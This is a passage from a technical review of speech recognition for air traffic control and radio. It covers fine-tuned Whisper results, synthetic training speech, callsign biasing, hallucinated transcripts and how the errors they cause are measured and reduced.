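### WhisperATC and the 1% error rate

The best-known fine-tuned models for air traffic speech are called WhisperATC. In *Whisper-ATC*, van Doorn, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Whisper's large-v2 model on 80% of ATCOSIM, the simulator recordings (8.37 hours), and on 80% of the one-hour public part of ATCO2, which is real radio (52 minutes). Later papers quote their results inconsistently.

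| Model | ATCO2 (live radio), WER | ATCOSIM (simulator), WER |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Whisper | 24.03% | 16.74% |
| Fine-tuned on ATCO2 | 14.66% | 15.84% |
| Fine-tuned on ATCOSIM | 34.34% | 1.19% |
| Fine-tuned on both | 13.46% | 1.17% |

All of these figures use a normaliser that splits numbers into single digits and a text prompt containing aviation terms. Without either, plain Whisper had a WER of 79.11% on ATCOSIM. The normaliser alone reduced this to 17.98%, so formatting probably accounts for most of the 80% error rates that the Singaporean teams reported for the same recordings. Chew and colleagues miscopied plain Whisper's 16.74% on ATCOSIM, shown in the table above, as WhisperATC's result on ATCO2.

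The WER of 1.17%, about one wrong word in 85, does not show that the problem is solved, because the test was unusually easy, with only ten speakers, no pilots and no radio link. Van Doorn and colleagues divided the recordings at random, so all ten voices were probably in both the training and the test data. When they kept two speakers out of training, the WER on those two was 3.88%, more than three times as high.

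On real radio recordings from ATCO2, the model trained only on ATCOSIM had a higher error rate than plain Whisper (34.34% against 24.03%). The same normaliser was applied to both, so formatting can't explain the increase. Van Doorn and colleagues think the model had become too specialised in clean audio from a few speakers. *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?* (2026) found the same weakness in a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned only on ATCOSIM. On recordings of hobbyists playing online air traffic simulations, that model's WER was 46.7% for controllers and 75.2% for pilots. A related model also trained on Czech radio had a WER of 19.9% for controllers and 30.6% for pilots.

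Model size also matters more for radio speech than for simulator speech. On ATCOSIM, which contains simulator speech, a fine-tuned Whisper small had an error rate of 1.50%, close to the large model's 1.19%. On ATCO2, which contains radio speech, the rates were 22.79% and 14.66%. A developer who tested only on simulator speech would see little reason to choose the larger model.

van Doorn and colleagues also tried the method on a week of recordings from Dutch control towers. Training on 2 hours and 23 minutes of this speech cut the WER from 32.02% to 13.28%. From one call, plain Whisper produced "Total green warfare elevator level four VHF final eight right". The fine-tuned model wrote "Tower, good morning, KLM eight zero four; we are final eighteen, right".

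Even the 13% error rate may somewhat understate the errors in live use. The annotators rejected some files that were too noisy or not in English, but a live system has to handle whatever it receives. The recordings had no speaker labels, so the same controllers may appear in both the training and test data. The tests were also small, with 37 minutes of Dutch speech and 113 ATCO2 recordings. Still, the 13% measured after adapting with two and a half hours of local data is a much better guide to live performance than the 1% measured on a simulator.

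### Other recognisers trained on local speech

Results from other regions follow the same pattern. Wee and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper small using 37 hours of radio speech with Southeast Asian accents and reached a WER of 9.82%. They filtered and distorted some of the training audio to imitate a radio receiver. The best WhisperATC model they tried had a WER of 55.33% on the same recordings, so training on air traffic speech from elsewhere worked much less well than training on local data.

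Their larger model, Whisper large-v3 turbo, had a slightly lower error rate than the small one on the set used to choose between models (11.8% against 12.2%) but a higher error rate in the final test (11.76% against 9.82%). As with the Chicago police recordings, the ranking depended on the test set.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) led HAAWAII, a European project on speech recognition for air traffic controllers and pilots. The project began with a recogniser trained on 3,000 hours of everyday English and on air traffic radio, but not on live speech from Britain or Iceland. According to DLR's article *A mutual understanding*, the recogniser initially got 30 to 40% of words wrong on speech from those countries. After controllers in both countries transcribed their own radio traffic for training, it recognised over 95% of controllers' words and over 90% of pilots'.

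The fall from about 80% to under 15% at Embry-Riddle probably belongs with these results, though it is harder to interpret. AVweb says the researchers modified an existing model, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement came from formatting. The same article reports that Archer Aviation has trained a model called ZEE on more than 100,000 hours of air traffic radio, to display transmissions as text on a pilot's iPad. That is thousands of times more audio than van Doorn and colleagues used, but the amount of data is little evidence of how well the model handles an airport missing from its training data. The companies involved have released no accuracy figures.

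### Synthetic speech and machine-made transcripts

Because transcribed radio speech is scarce, researchers have tried to synthesise it. Bagat, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition*, using four hours of human-transcribed ATCO2 recordings. They split the recordings into four parts and rotated them so that each test used an hour of speech the recogniser had not trained on. Fine-tuning Whisper small on 72 minutes of real speech reduced its WER from 63.32% to 22.69%.

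Text-to-speech software read transcripts of real radio calls in a cloned voice. Voice conversion kept the original recording but replaced the speaker's voice with another person's. Accent conversion changed the pronunciation. The researchers could also pass the results through a simulated radio channel, which removed high and low frequencies and added back the noise they had separated from the original call.

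| Training data | Synthetic speech only, WER | Real and synthetic speech, WER |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | 53.88% | 22.90% |
| Text-to-speech with simulated radio | 33.77% | 21.69% |
| Voice conversion with simulated radio | 24.18% | 22.54% |
| Added foreign accents, no simulated radio | 38.22% | 21.64% |
| Accents, voice conversion and text-to-speech, with simulated radio | 28.05% | 22.91% |

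The best mixture of synthetic methods reached an error rate of 28.05% without any real audio in the training set, and voice conversion alone did better. Neither result shows that an air traffic service can skip collecting recordings. Voice conversion starts from real transcribed calls and keeps their wording, rhythm and accent, so anyone who can use it already has real recordings, and training on those gave a slightly lower error rate than training on the converted audio.

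Adding plain text-to-speech to the real recordings brought no improvement. With the simulated radio channel, the WER fell slightly, by one percentage point to 21.69%. Foreign accents helped about as much, and Bagat and colleagues found both gains statistically significant. Adding speech converted from the speakers' foreign accents to native English raised the WER to 25.92%. Synthetic speech therefore helped only when it reproduced what makes the radio traffic difficult, namely the channel and the foreign accents.

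Synthetic speech may be more useful for words that rarely occur in recordings. Chew and colleagues generated most of the training speech for ASTRA, their controller-training simulator, partly to cover Singaporean place names. The speech synthesiser mispronounced some of these names, so the team gave it respelled versions, such as "leh-bar" for "Lebar", but trained the recogniser to write the normal spelling.

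Another approach collects real speech and transcribes it automatically. The YouTube paper collected over 2,000 hours of streams in which hobbyists play air traffic controllers. Three recognisers transcribed each clip, and a language model merged their transcripts and discarded clips that weren't air traffic speech. In a hand-checked sample, the merged transcripts had a WER of 10.2% for controllers and 18.3% for pilots. A small recogniser trained on 464 hours of this material had a WER of 21.1% on ATCO2. The paper compares this with 35.6% for published models trained on smaller, human-transcribed sets.

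Variety seems to have outweighed the mistakes in the transcripts. However, the YouTube paper relied indirectly on human transcribers, because by far the most accurate of its three recognisers was a Whisper model that others had fine-tuned on human-transcribed air traffic speech.

### Telling the recogniser which aircraft are there

In air traffic control, contextual biasing makes a recogniser favour the callsigns of aircraft currently in the sector. Radar and flight plans supply the list of these callsigns.

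Radar data contains abbreviated callsigns, so software must expand them into the words people say. For example, TVS12AB becomes "Skytravel one two alfa bravo". *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* repeats this expansion for each call, using the aircraft present at that moment. *Contextual Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes the list of callsigns as prior knowledge that narrows the recogniser's search.

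The next step uses a lattice, a network of the candidate words that the recogniser considered. Each path through the lattice is a possible transcript with a score. The software builds a smaller network from the callsign list and combines the two, which adds a bonus to every path that contains a listed callsign. In simplified form:

$$\text{score}(Y)=\log P_{\text{audio}}(X\mid Y)+\alpha\log P_{\text{LM}}(Y)+\beta\,c(Y)$$

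Here c(Y) is 1 if the transcript Y contains a listed callsign and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose noise makes "one two alfa papa" more likely than the correct "one two alfa bravo" by three to two. If only the correct callsign is on the list, and the bonus multiplies its odds by ten, it becomes the more likely of the two by almost seven to one. The method can't help if the recogniser has already dropped the correct words from the lattice.

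*Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) measured the effect of biasing on real radio speech. Callsign recognition improved by a relative 15.0% on a one-hour test and 12.8% on a four-hour test. Over whole transmissions the gains were only 3.4% and 2.4%, because most words aren't part of a callsign. The callsign lists averaged 140 and 214 entries per transmission. Earlier work it cites found that results generally start to worsen above about 1,000 entries, so adding every aircraft in the region as a precaution would be a mistake.

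The list can also be used to correct a transcript after the recogniser has finished. *A two-step approach to leverage contextual data* (2022) first boosts the listed callsigns inside the recogniser, then looks for callsigns in the text that match no aircraft on radar and tries to correct them. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) describes one way to correct a callsign. A program finds the words that form it, compares them with every callsign on the list, and picks the one that needs the fewest changes, with some changes counting more than others.

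Whisper accepts context as a written prompt. When van Doorn and colleagues added radar information to the prompt for ATCO2, the WER fell from 29.05% to 24.03%. A prompt with only generic aviation terms helped a little on ATCOSIM, but on the Dutch tower recordings, which had no radar data, prompting raised the WER from 32.02% to 35.09%. A prompt makes certain words more likely to appear in the transcript, even if nobody said them.

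#### The HAAWAII results

The largest reported gain from a callsign list is in *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues), where the list raised the command recognition rate by more than 20 percentage points. With every part of the system working, the rate for controllers was 90% in real time and 93% when the software processed recordings afterwards.

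The 20 points came from the stage that turns text into commands, not from the recogniser. Helmke and colleagues had the software interpret the same transcripts with and without the list. Much of the benefit is therefore unrelated to mishearing. Controllers and pilots often shorten callsigns, and software can't work out the full callsign without data on which aircraft are nearby. Under the scoring rules, a wrong callsign also makes every command in the transmission count as wrong.

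| Recordings | Recogniser's WER | Commands recognised from perfect transcripts | Average callsigns on the list | Spoken callsigns missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt ground traffic, controllers (simulation) | 3.2% | 97.1% | 9 | 2.3% |
| Vienna approach, controllers (simulation) | 3.1% | 99.1% | 21 | 0.02% |
| London, controllers (live) | 1.8% | 92.3% | 51 | 4.1% |
| London, pilots (live) | 4.6% | 91.0% | 51 | 4.1% |
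| Iceland, controllers (live) | 3.1% | 92.2% | 19 | 5.5% |
| Iceland, pilots (live) | 6.2% | 89.2% | 19 | 5.5% |

On live recordings, the software failed to recognise between 8 and 11% of commands even with a perfect transcript, so a better recogniser couldn't recover those. London controllers had the lowest WER in the table, but the software recognised a smaller share of their commands from perfect transcripts than it did in either simulation. This is further evidence that simulator results are a poor guide to live traffic.

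Knowing whether a controller or a pilot is speaking raised the command recognition rate by up to 16 points. The software also sometimes mistook a short pause for the end of a transmission and split it in two. In Frankfurt this happened in about 3% of transmissions. A repair step rejoined 85% of the split transmissions, which raised command recognition by 2.5 points. Helmke and colleagues regard the repair as second best to reading the signal from the controller's push-to-talk button.

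### Forgetting and local overfitting

Fine-tuning optimises a model only for the new recordings, so its performance on earlier material can fall. Researchers call a sharp fall catastrophic forgetting. Wee and colleagues cite a case at Airbus in which training a recogniser on Chinese-accented speech raised its error rate on accents it had handled before.

Chew and colleagues tested WhisperATC on general Singaporean English. The large model's WER was 35.61%, compared with 24.44% for plain Whisper, so fine-tuning on air traffic speech had apparently made it worse at ordinary English. But the small model's WER fell from 27.05% to 18.68%, so fine-tuning does not always have this effect.

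WER can also fail to show that fine-tuning has made a model worse on general speech. Chew and colleagues' fine-tuned model appears to have improved, with a WER of 21.17% against plain Whisper's 24.44%. But its character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, rose from 7.07% to 17.43%. Many of plain Whisper's word errors were probably small differences in spelling or punctuation, while the fine-tuned model got whole words wrong or left them out.

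A recogniser in a control tower should also handle ordinary English, because pilots in trouble often abandon standard phraseology and describe a fire or a sick passenger in their own words. A bad transcript could do the most harm in those calls.

Local overfitting is a narrower version of the same problem, in which the model becomes very accurate on one airport's voices, place names and equipment but less accurate elsewhere. Wee and colleagues' small model had a WER under 10% on local data but over 50% on both public collections, though formatting inflates the latter figures. A single control centre may accept this, but it would still have to retest the recogniser when new controllers arrive or the radio equipment changes.

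Mixing data sources worked for van Doorn and colleagues, whose model trained on both collections had the lowest error rate on each. But it can slightly reduce accuracy in a model's own domain, as the London and Iceland results in the 2022 benchmark showed.

### A listed but wrong callsign

Contextual biasing can make callsign errors harder to detect. A recogniser without a list of expected callsigns might write one that belongs to no aircraft in the area, and a simple check against radar would catch the mistake. A system that favours listed callsigns, or replaces unlisted ones with the nearest match, is more likely to write the callsign of another real aircraft, which the same check would miss.

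In tests by Helmke and colleagues, a controller said "Lufthansa four four six" and the recogniser transcribed "four five six". No flight with that number was present, but DLH446 and DLH457 were, and each differed from the transcript by one digit. The software assigned the instruction to DLH457, the wrong aircraft, because it had recognised the previous transmission, five seconds earlier, as addressed to that flight.

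This mistake came from a rule that consecutive transmissions usually concern the same aircraft. The rule makes sense when a pilot is answering a controller, and it helped with pilots' replies in the live recordings. It significantly increased errors on these controller-only recordings, in which controllers often move straight on to another aircraft.

An incomplete list creates the same danger. In Iceland the system had radar data but no flight plans, and every callsign beginning "Arctic Eagle" was missing from the list. If the correct callsign is unlisted but five times as likely as a similar listed one on the audio alone, a bonus that multiplies the listed callsign's odds by ten makes the wrong callsign twice as likely as the correct one. Helmke and colleagues found that their system performed quite well on average with missing callsigns and with lists of more than 100, but that average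 doesn't rule out frequent errors on unlisted callsigns.

The system would avoid some of these errors if it left the callsign blank when two listed aircraft match almost equally well. This would also lower the recognition rate, so a developer who tunes only for that rate has a reason to let the system guess.

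## Text that the recogniser invents

A recogniser that writes the wrong callsign has usually mistranscribed something a pilot or controller said, but recognisers can also hallucinate text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives examples in which Whisper transcribed a jackhammer as "thank you" and a car horn as "the train is coming up".

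### Why a decoder keeps writing

Static doesn't favour any particular word, so Whisper chooses each token mostly by which words usually follow one another. To write nothing, the decoder has to choose the end-of-text marker at the first step. Suppose that over static it gives "thank" a probability of 0.3 and the marker 0.25. Software that always takes the most likely token writes "thank". The next word, "you", might then have a probability of 0.95 whatever the audio contains, so a difference of 0.05 at the first step produces a whole invented phrase.

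As a safeguard, Whisper's standard software discards a segment if the decoder gives the "no speech" marker a probability above a threshold, 0.6 by default. But this probability comes from the same decoder that produces the false text. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a simple classifier could separate speech from other sounds using the decoder's internal vectors, even for sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words. These vectors therefore contain the information needed to reject such sounds, but the decoder's output doesn't reliably reflect it.

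A CTC recogniser normally outputs blanks when nobody is speaking. Because it predicts each letter separately, it could output "thank you" over static only if the audio gave some support to every letter in turn. When the audio is weak, it is more likely to drop words or output fragments. It can still invent words, because its encoder mixes information across frames and can learn some common word patterns.

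*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared Whisper large-v3 with a CTC recogniser on UrbanSound8K, which contains 8,732 short clips of city noise. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips and the CTC recogniser for 13.52%. Most of Whisper's outputs were short, and for 55.2% of the clips the output was just "so", but 8.5% of its invented outputs were longer than five tokens.

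The Chicago police recordings show a similar difference on real speech. Srivastava and colleagues measured insertion rates of 14.0 to 16.5% for Whisper and 4.1 to 5.5% for off-the-shelf CTC models. The CTC models left out 16.6 to 21.7% of words, more than Whisper. Two standard transducers inserted only 2.8% but left out about 30%. An insertion may be a stray "the", so these figures overstate how much text the recognisers invented. The models also had different training data.

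Transducers do take their earlier output into account, which could lead them to invent sentences too. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tested a CTC model and a transducer on 10,058 recordings, most of them degraded by echoes, clipping, gaps of noise or other damage. They flagged transcripts mainly when no run of four words matched the reference, which a single wrong word can cause in a short sentence. Most of the flagged transcripts were ordinary recognition errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 1 of the 185 flagged CTC transcripts and 8 of the 116 flagged transducer transcripts as fluent inventions. A sample of the unflagged transcripts suggests that the transducer produced about 28 more, for an overall rate near 0.4%.

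Sayed and colleagues also disabled the last block of each encoder to see what happens when the output loses its connection to the audio. The CTC model mostly produced garbled fragments, and the transducer repeated itself. They judged 354 outputs from this and related tests, and none was a fluent invention. However, all the original recordings contained speech, so the experiment doesn't show what either model does with a long stretch of static.

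### Interviews with people who have aphasia

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of invented text in transcripts of real speech. It used interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to speak. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

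They ran the segments through OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. Because invented text often changed between runs, they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about egg wash.

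Koenecke and colleagues confirmed by hand that 187 segments, or 1.4%, contained invented text. Across both runs, these segments produced 312 transcripts with inventions, about 1% of all transcripts. They judged 38% of the 312 harmful. Some 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% imitated an authority such as a video presenter or linked to a website. In one case, the recogniser added "killed a number of people" to a speaker's description of a boy with an umbrella. The true number is probably higher, because the method missed any inventions that were identical in both runs.

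The recogniser invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups by age, education and other characteristics. They suspected that long pauses caused it. On average, 41% of the recording time for people with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group.

Pauses predicted inventions in the study's statistical model, but the effect was modest. Increasing the share of silence from 15% to 41% raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, while ten extra words raise them by about 75%.

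When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. That spring, 312 of 374 transcripts of the same segments had contained it, so chance can't explain the fall. They attribute the fall to an update to Whisper in November. They also ran the segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time.

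That conclusion was too strong. Koenecke and colleagues had picked the 187 segments because Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser may fail on different ones. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) chose clips on which Whisper large-v3 got stuck repeating itself. Even the closely related turbo version did so on only 17.2% of them.

### Recordings without speech

If a recording contains no speech, any words in its transcript are invented. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such recordings, including traffic, animals, artificial noise and pure silence. The model produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them.

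The ten most common invented phrases made up more than half of all inventions. "Thank you" accounted for a quarter and "thanks for watching" for another tenth. Other inventions included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from web videos. Whisper's training transcripts probably contained such phrases where the audio was music or silence.

How often Whisper invented text depended heavily on the length of the recording. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, and Whisper invented text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. It often produced different words for the same sound at different lengths. They also added noise before or after the speech in 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. The new transcripts contained a loop or a known false phrase in 11.9% of cases with ten seconds of noise and 44.5% with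 thirty.

Published rates of invented text for the same model vary widely because researchers count differently. On the city-noise clips, Wang and colleagues counted any output, even a full stop. *AURA* (2026) measured 98.00% on the raw text but 89.18% after normalisation. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala left Whisper's "no speech" safeguard on and measured 76.08%.

### Remedies and their side effects

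#### Detecting speech first

A speech detector is a small model that estimates whether anyone is speaking in each short stretch of audio. The software removes stretches without detected speech before the recogniser processes the recording. In a test by Barański and colleagues on speech with added noises, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8% without a detector, 68.3% with the older WebRTC detector and 8.0% with the newer Silero detector.

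Results depend on the noise as well as the detector. Wang and colleagues report that a version of Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, so up to two-fifths of similar noise could still reach the recogniser. A detector can also remove faint speech, which then never appears in the transcript.

#### Deleting known false phrases

Because Whisper's inventions are repetitive, software can find and delete them. Barański and colleagues combined a list of common inventions with a step that removes loops, which reduced the WER in the same test to 17.1%. Adding the Silero detector reduced it to 6.5%. They found no remaining inventions, but they counted only loops and phrases on the list, all of which the method deletes, so the count had to be zero.

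The list also has to leave out phrases that people really say. Barański and colleagues excluded "thank you", the most common invented phrase. Zolkepli compiled a much longer list of 40,891 phrases. On clips without voices, 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list, but so did about a fifth of its outputs on clips with speech. He concludes that such a list is useful only for audio already identified as containing no speech.

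Removing loops is risky on radio, where repetition carries meaning. A filter that deleted every repeated word would change "one one zero" to "one zero" and "mayday mayday mayday" to "mayday". A safer filter would remove only much longer runs.

#### Retraining a few attention heads

Each layer of Whisper large-v3's decoder has 20 attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next. Wang and colleagues switched off the head with the same number in every layer, one number at a time, and counted how often the model invented text. Switching off the worst three together cut the rate of invented text on city noise from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the WER on clean audiobooks from 2.12% to 3.57%.

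They then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of noise with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, wrote text for 15.51% of the clips, a reduction of over 80%, and had a WER of 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way almost eliminated invented text but raised the WER to 100%, presumably because the model had learned to write nothing.

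*AURA* reports an even lower rate, 2.10%, from its own version of the three-head method, with a WER of 2.10%. It also reports that training a related method for 25 passes through the data instead of 5 cut inventions from 4.80% to 0.97% but raised the WER on clean audiobooks from 2.19% to 15.21%.

#### Removing a direction from the decoder's vectors

The method of Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala needs no retraining. They collected the decoder's internal vectors for noises that made Whisper invent text and for noises that it correctly left blank. Subtracting one group from the other reveals the main directions in which the vectors differ. While Whisper is running, the software removes the part of each vector that lies along those directions:

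$$h'=h-\alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

Here h is the decoder's vector at one layer, the rows of B are the chosen directions, and α sets how much to remove. For Whisper large-v3, four directions were enough. The change raises the probability of the "no speech" marker on noise, so Whisper's own safeguard rejects more of it.

Removing these directions every time also worsens the transcription of real speech, so a "gated" version removes them only when Whisper gives at least a 5% probability that nobody is speaking. The table shows results for Whisper large-v3. The second column is an average over three collections of non-speech sounds, and the last two columns are for clean audiobooks.

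| Method | Non-speech clips given text | WER on speech | Speech clips discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's default safeguard | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Stricter "no speech" threshold | 46.0% | 4.15% | 0.08% |
| List of false phrases | 44.1% | – | – |
| Speech detector (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Projection, gated | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Projection, always on | 0.85% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

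The speech detector was almost as good as gated projection at preventing invented text and much better at preserving speech. Gated projection needs no separate model, but it discarded about one in 35 clear recordings, which would be unacceptable for distress calls. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful segments and flagging them for review. The phrase list did badly partly because they built it from a small set of sounds.

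#### Teaching the difference

Training a recogniser on noise with empty transcripts may make it less likely to transcribe anything, including real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training data. It produced text for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the model it was based on. But it also recovered fewer short spoken phrases (41.1%, down from 68.0%) and produced no text for 58% of clips containing repeated speech.

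His solution was to train on both kinds of example. He used synthetic speech to produce recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so the model learned to write "thank you" when somebody says it and to leave the transcript empty when the audio contains no speech. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these recordings. The recordings reduced invented text on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

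His best model reduced the share of quiet room noise clips with invented text from 61.9% to 2.4%. It also recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the recordings in a harder set without voices, though he had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them.

### Newer recognisers and speech-input models

Newer recognisers still invent text. The broadest evidence comes from *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven recognisers on recordings of companies' earnings calls. The study used clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, and professional annotators marked any text that matched no sound in the recording. The final set contains 3,611 clips.

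| Recogniser | Clips with invented text | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.16% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.46% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 29.4% | 37.33% |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.10% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.48% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 33.7% | 42.91% |

Rates in ordinary use should be far lower, because these clips were deliberately difficult. But the results show that NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet models can also invent text. Parakeet is related to the transducer that Sayed and colleagues found rarely invented fluent text. Definitions explain much of the difference between the two results, since the annotators of these clips counted even a single false "you" or "okay". Ten stock phrases made up 83% of Parakeet's inventions. Most of the inventions were minor, but GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of them as seriously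 changing the meaning.

CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned for word-for-word transcripts, had the lowest rate. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that the model produced no harmful inventions on the aphasia recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, but looped on 10 of them.

Recognisers built around large language models seem to invent very little text on standard tests. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026), the rate of invented text on English benchmarks was at most 0.014% for every model. The rate was higher on speech that switches between languages, reaching 1.778% for Qwen3-Omni. Pilots and controllers who switch to a local language could cause similar failures. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) attributes its own recogniser's low rate partly to training with added noise.

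Benchmark recordings nearly always contain clear speech. *HalluAudio* (2026) gave speech-input models a clip with no intelligible speech, and many produced fluent, specific transcripts, while some answered that they could not tell what was said. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to self-attention that gives too much weight to text and too little to audio, a weakness much like Whisper's.

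Speech-input models can also fail in ways that Whisper rarely does. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes recognisers that translated speech instead of transcribing it, or followed an instruction in the audio. If a caller says "tell me how to stop the bleeding", such a model might write first-aid advice instead of transcribing the request.

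### Why word error rate hides the problem

WER is undefined for a recording without speech, because the reference contains no words. Test sets contain few such recordings, because their creators usually keep only the parts where people are talking. Zolkepli searched several collections for looping text and for words transcribed where a detector found no speech. He found them in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which is uncut YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which draws on podcasts and YouTube but keeps only the speech.

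Even when a test includes inventions, they may add little to the average WER. If a recogniser adds an invented eight-word sentence to ten of 1,000 calls, each 11 words long, the overall WER rises by only 0.7 percentage points. In HALAS, some transcripts with invented text had a WER as low as 6.25%. CrisperWhisper had a higher WER than Whisper large-v3 but invented text less often, so a buyer who compared only their WERs would choose Whisper large-v3, which invents text more often.

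Loops, by contrast, can greatly raise the average WER. The Malay model that Zolkepli tested had a WER of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech, but this fell to 33.9% when he removed the roughly 1% of clips with long loops. A single average can therefore nearly hide rare inventions or make a recogniser look much less accurate than it is on most clips.

WER also does not measure how easily a reader can spot an error. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader of "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins". Readers have no such clue when the recogniser invents a sentence.

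### Push-to-talk radio

On push-to-talk radio, a few seconds of speech may come between long stretches of silence, static and clicks. Barański and colleagues' results suggest that these long stretches are the main danger. Short ones seem to matter less, since adding two seconds of room noise before and after a spoken phrase barely affected the original Whisper models in Zolkepli's tests.

Srivastava and colleagues had already separated the Chicago transmissions from the silence around them, so Whisper's insertions came from audio in which somebody was talking. A live system that also processed the gaps could insert more words. The radio's push-to-talk signal can show when to start and stop transcribing, but a recording from a public website may not include it, and the signal doesn't help when somebody holds the button down without speaking.

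Whisper's built-in safeguards may also be missing from the software that runs it. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program companies use to run models for many users, doesn't offer the "no speech" threshold or the other settings that reject doubtful output. An operator who tested Whisper with OpenAI's software and then moved it to vLLM could see more invented text from the same model.

Some invented text is harder to spot than "thanks for watching", which a dispatcher would recognise as false. In HALAS, all seven recognisers invented "question" and "ahead", words that fit into an earnings call. Fine-tuning on radio traffic might replace the phrases from videos with common radio ones. If the recogniser then invented "ten four", the transcript would show that an officer had acknowledged a message when nobody had answered.

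## From transcript to instruction

Before a controller can use a transcript, software has to identify which aircraft it concerns and what that aircraft should do. A wrong word may make this step fail or have no effect, depending on the word and on what other traffic data the software has.

### From word errors to command errors

The simplest estimate assumes that every word has the same chance of being wrong, whatever happens to the words around it. An instruction with n critical words then survives with probability

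$$P(\text{all } n \text{ words correct})=(1-\text{WER})^n$$

The invented call "Lufthansa four nine nine descend flight level one one zero" has ten words. At a WER of 3.1%, each word has a 96.9% chance of being right, so the chance that all ten are right is 0.969¹⁰, or about 73%. More than a quarter of such calls would therefore contain at least one error. The estimate is rough, partly because WER also counts inserted words.

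Real systems do much better than the formula predicts. In the Prague recordings, for example, 96.6% of commands were recognised, compared with a predicted 82%. Helmke and colleagues found similar gaps in other recordings of live traffic, including for some recognisers adapted to a single speaker, which made many more errors.

| Recordings | WER | Average words per command | Formula | Commands recognised |
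|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 5.1% | 5.6 | 75% | 89.9% |
| Vienna, single-speaker recogniser | 9.5% | 5.6 | 57% | 82.7% |
| Prague, single-speaker recogniser | 13.5% | 7.0 | 36% | 76.8% |

Errors tend to cluster, which explains part of the gap. Suppose a recogniser gets 31 words wrong across 100 ten-word calls. If the errors fall at random, about 73 calls will have no errors. If static or an unfamiliar accent concentrates the errors in a few calls, with three wrong words in each, about 90 will have none.

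Many words are also redundant. In one of Helmke and colleagues' examples, a controller said "you will be following a heavy triple seven speed now two fifty or below". The recogniser produced "level four one heavy triple seven speed now two fifty", and the software couldn't classify seven of the ten words. It still extracted a speed of 250, because the recogniser had transcribed "speed" and "two fifty" correctly. But the transcript omitted "or below", so the software extracted an exact speed instead of an upper limit.

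Recognisers use the list of aircraft in the area to correct many callsigns, but a correction can count as a word error. Helmke and colleagues describe a controller who clearly says "Austrian two three one" when the only similar flight on the list is AUA331. The recogniser outputs "Austrian three three one", which adds an error to the WER but probably identifies the aircraft the controller meant. The pilot still heard "two three one", and a controller who looks at the screen will see the intended callsign, with no hint of having said a different one.

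The formula can also overestimate accuracy, because it applies the average error rate to every word. Digits and place names are often harder than the rest, as the Chicago police recordings and the long callsigns in *ATCCaps* showed. If a recogniser has a WER of 3% overall but 8% on digits, it will get a three-digit flight level right 78% of the time, compared with 91% at the overall rate.

### The Frankfurt apron

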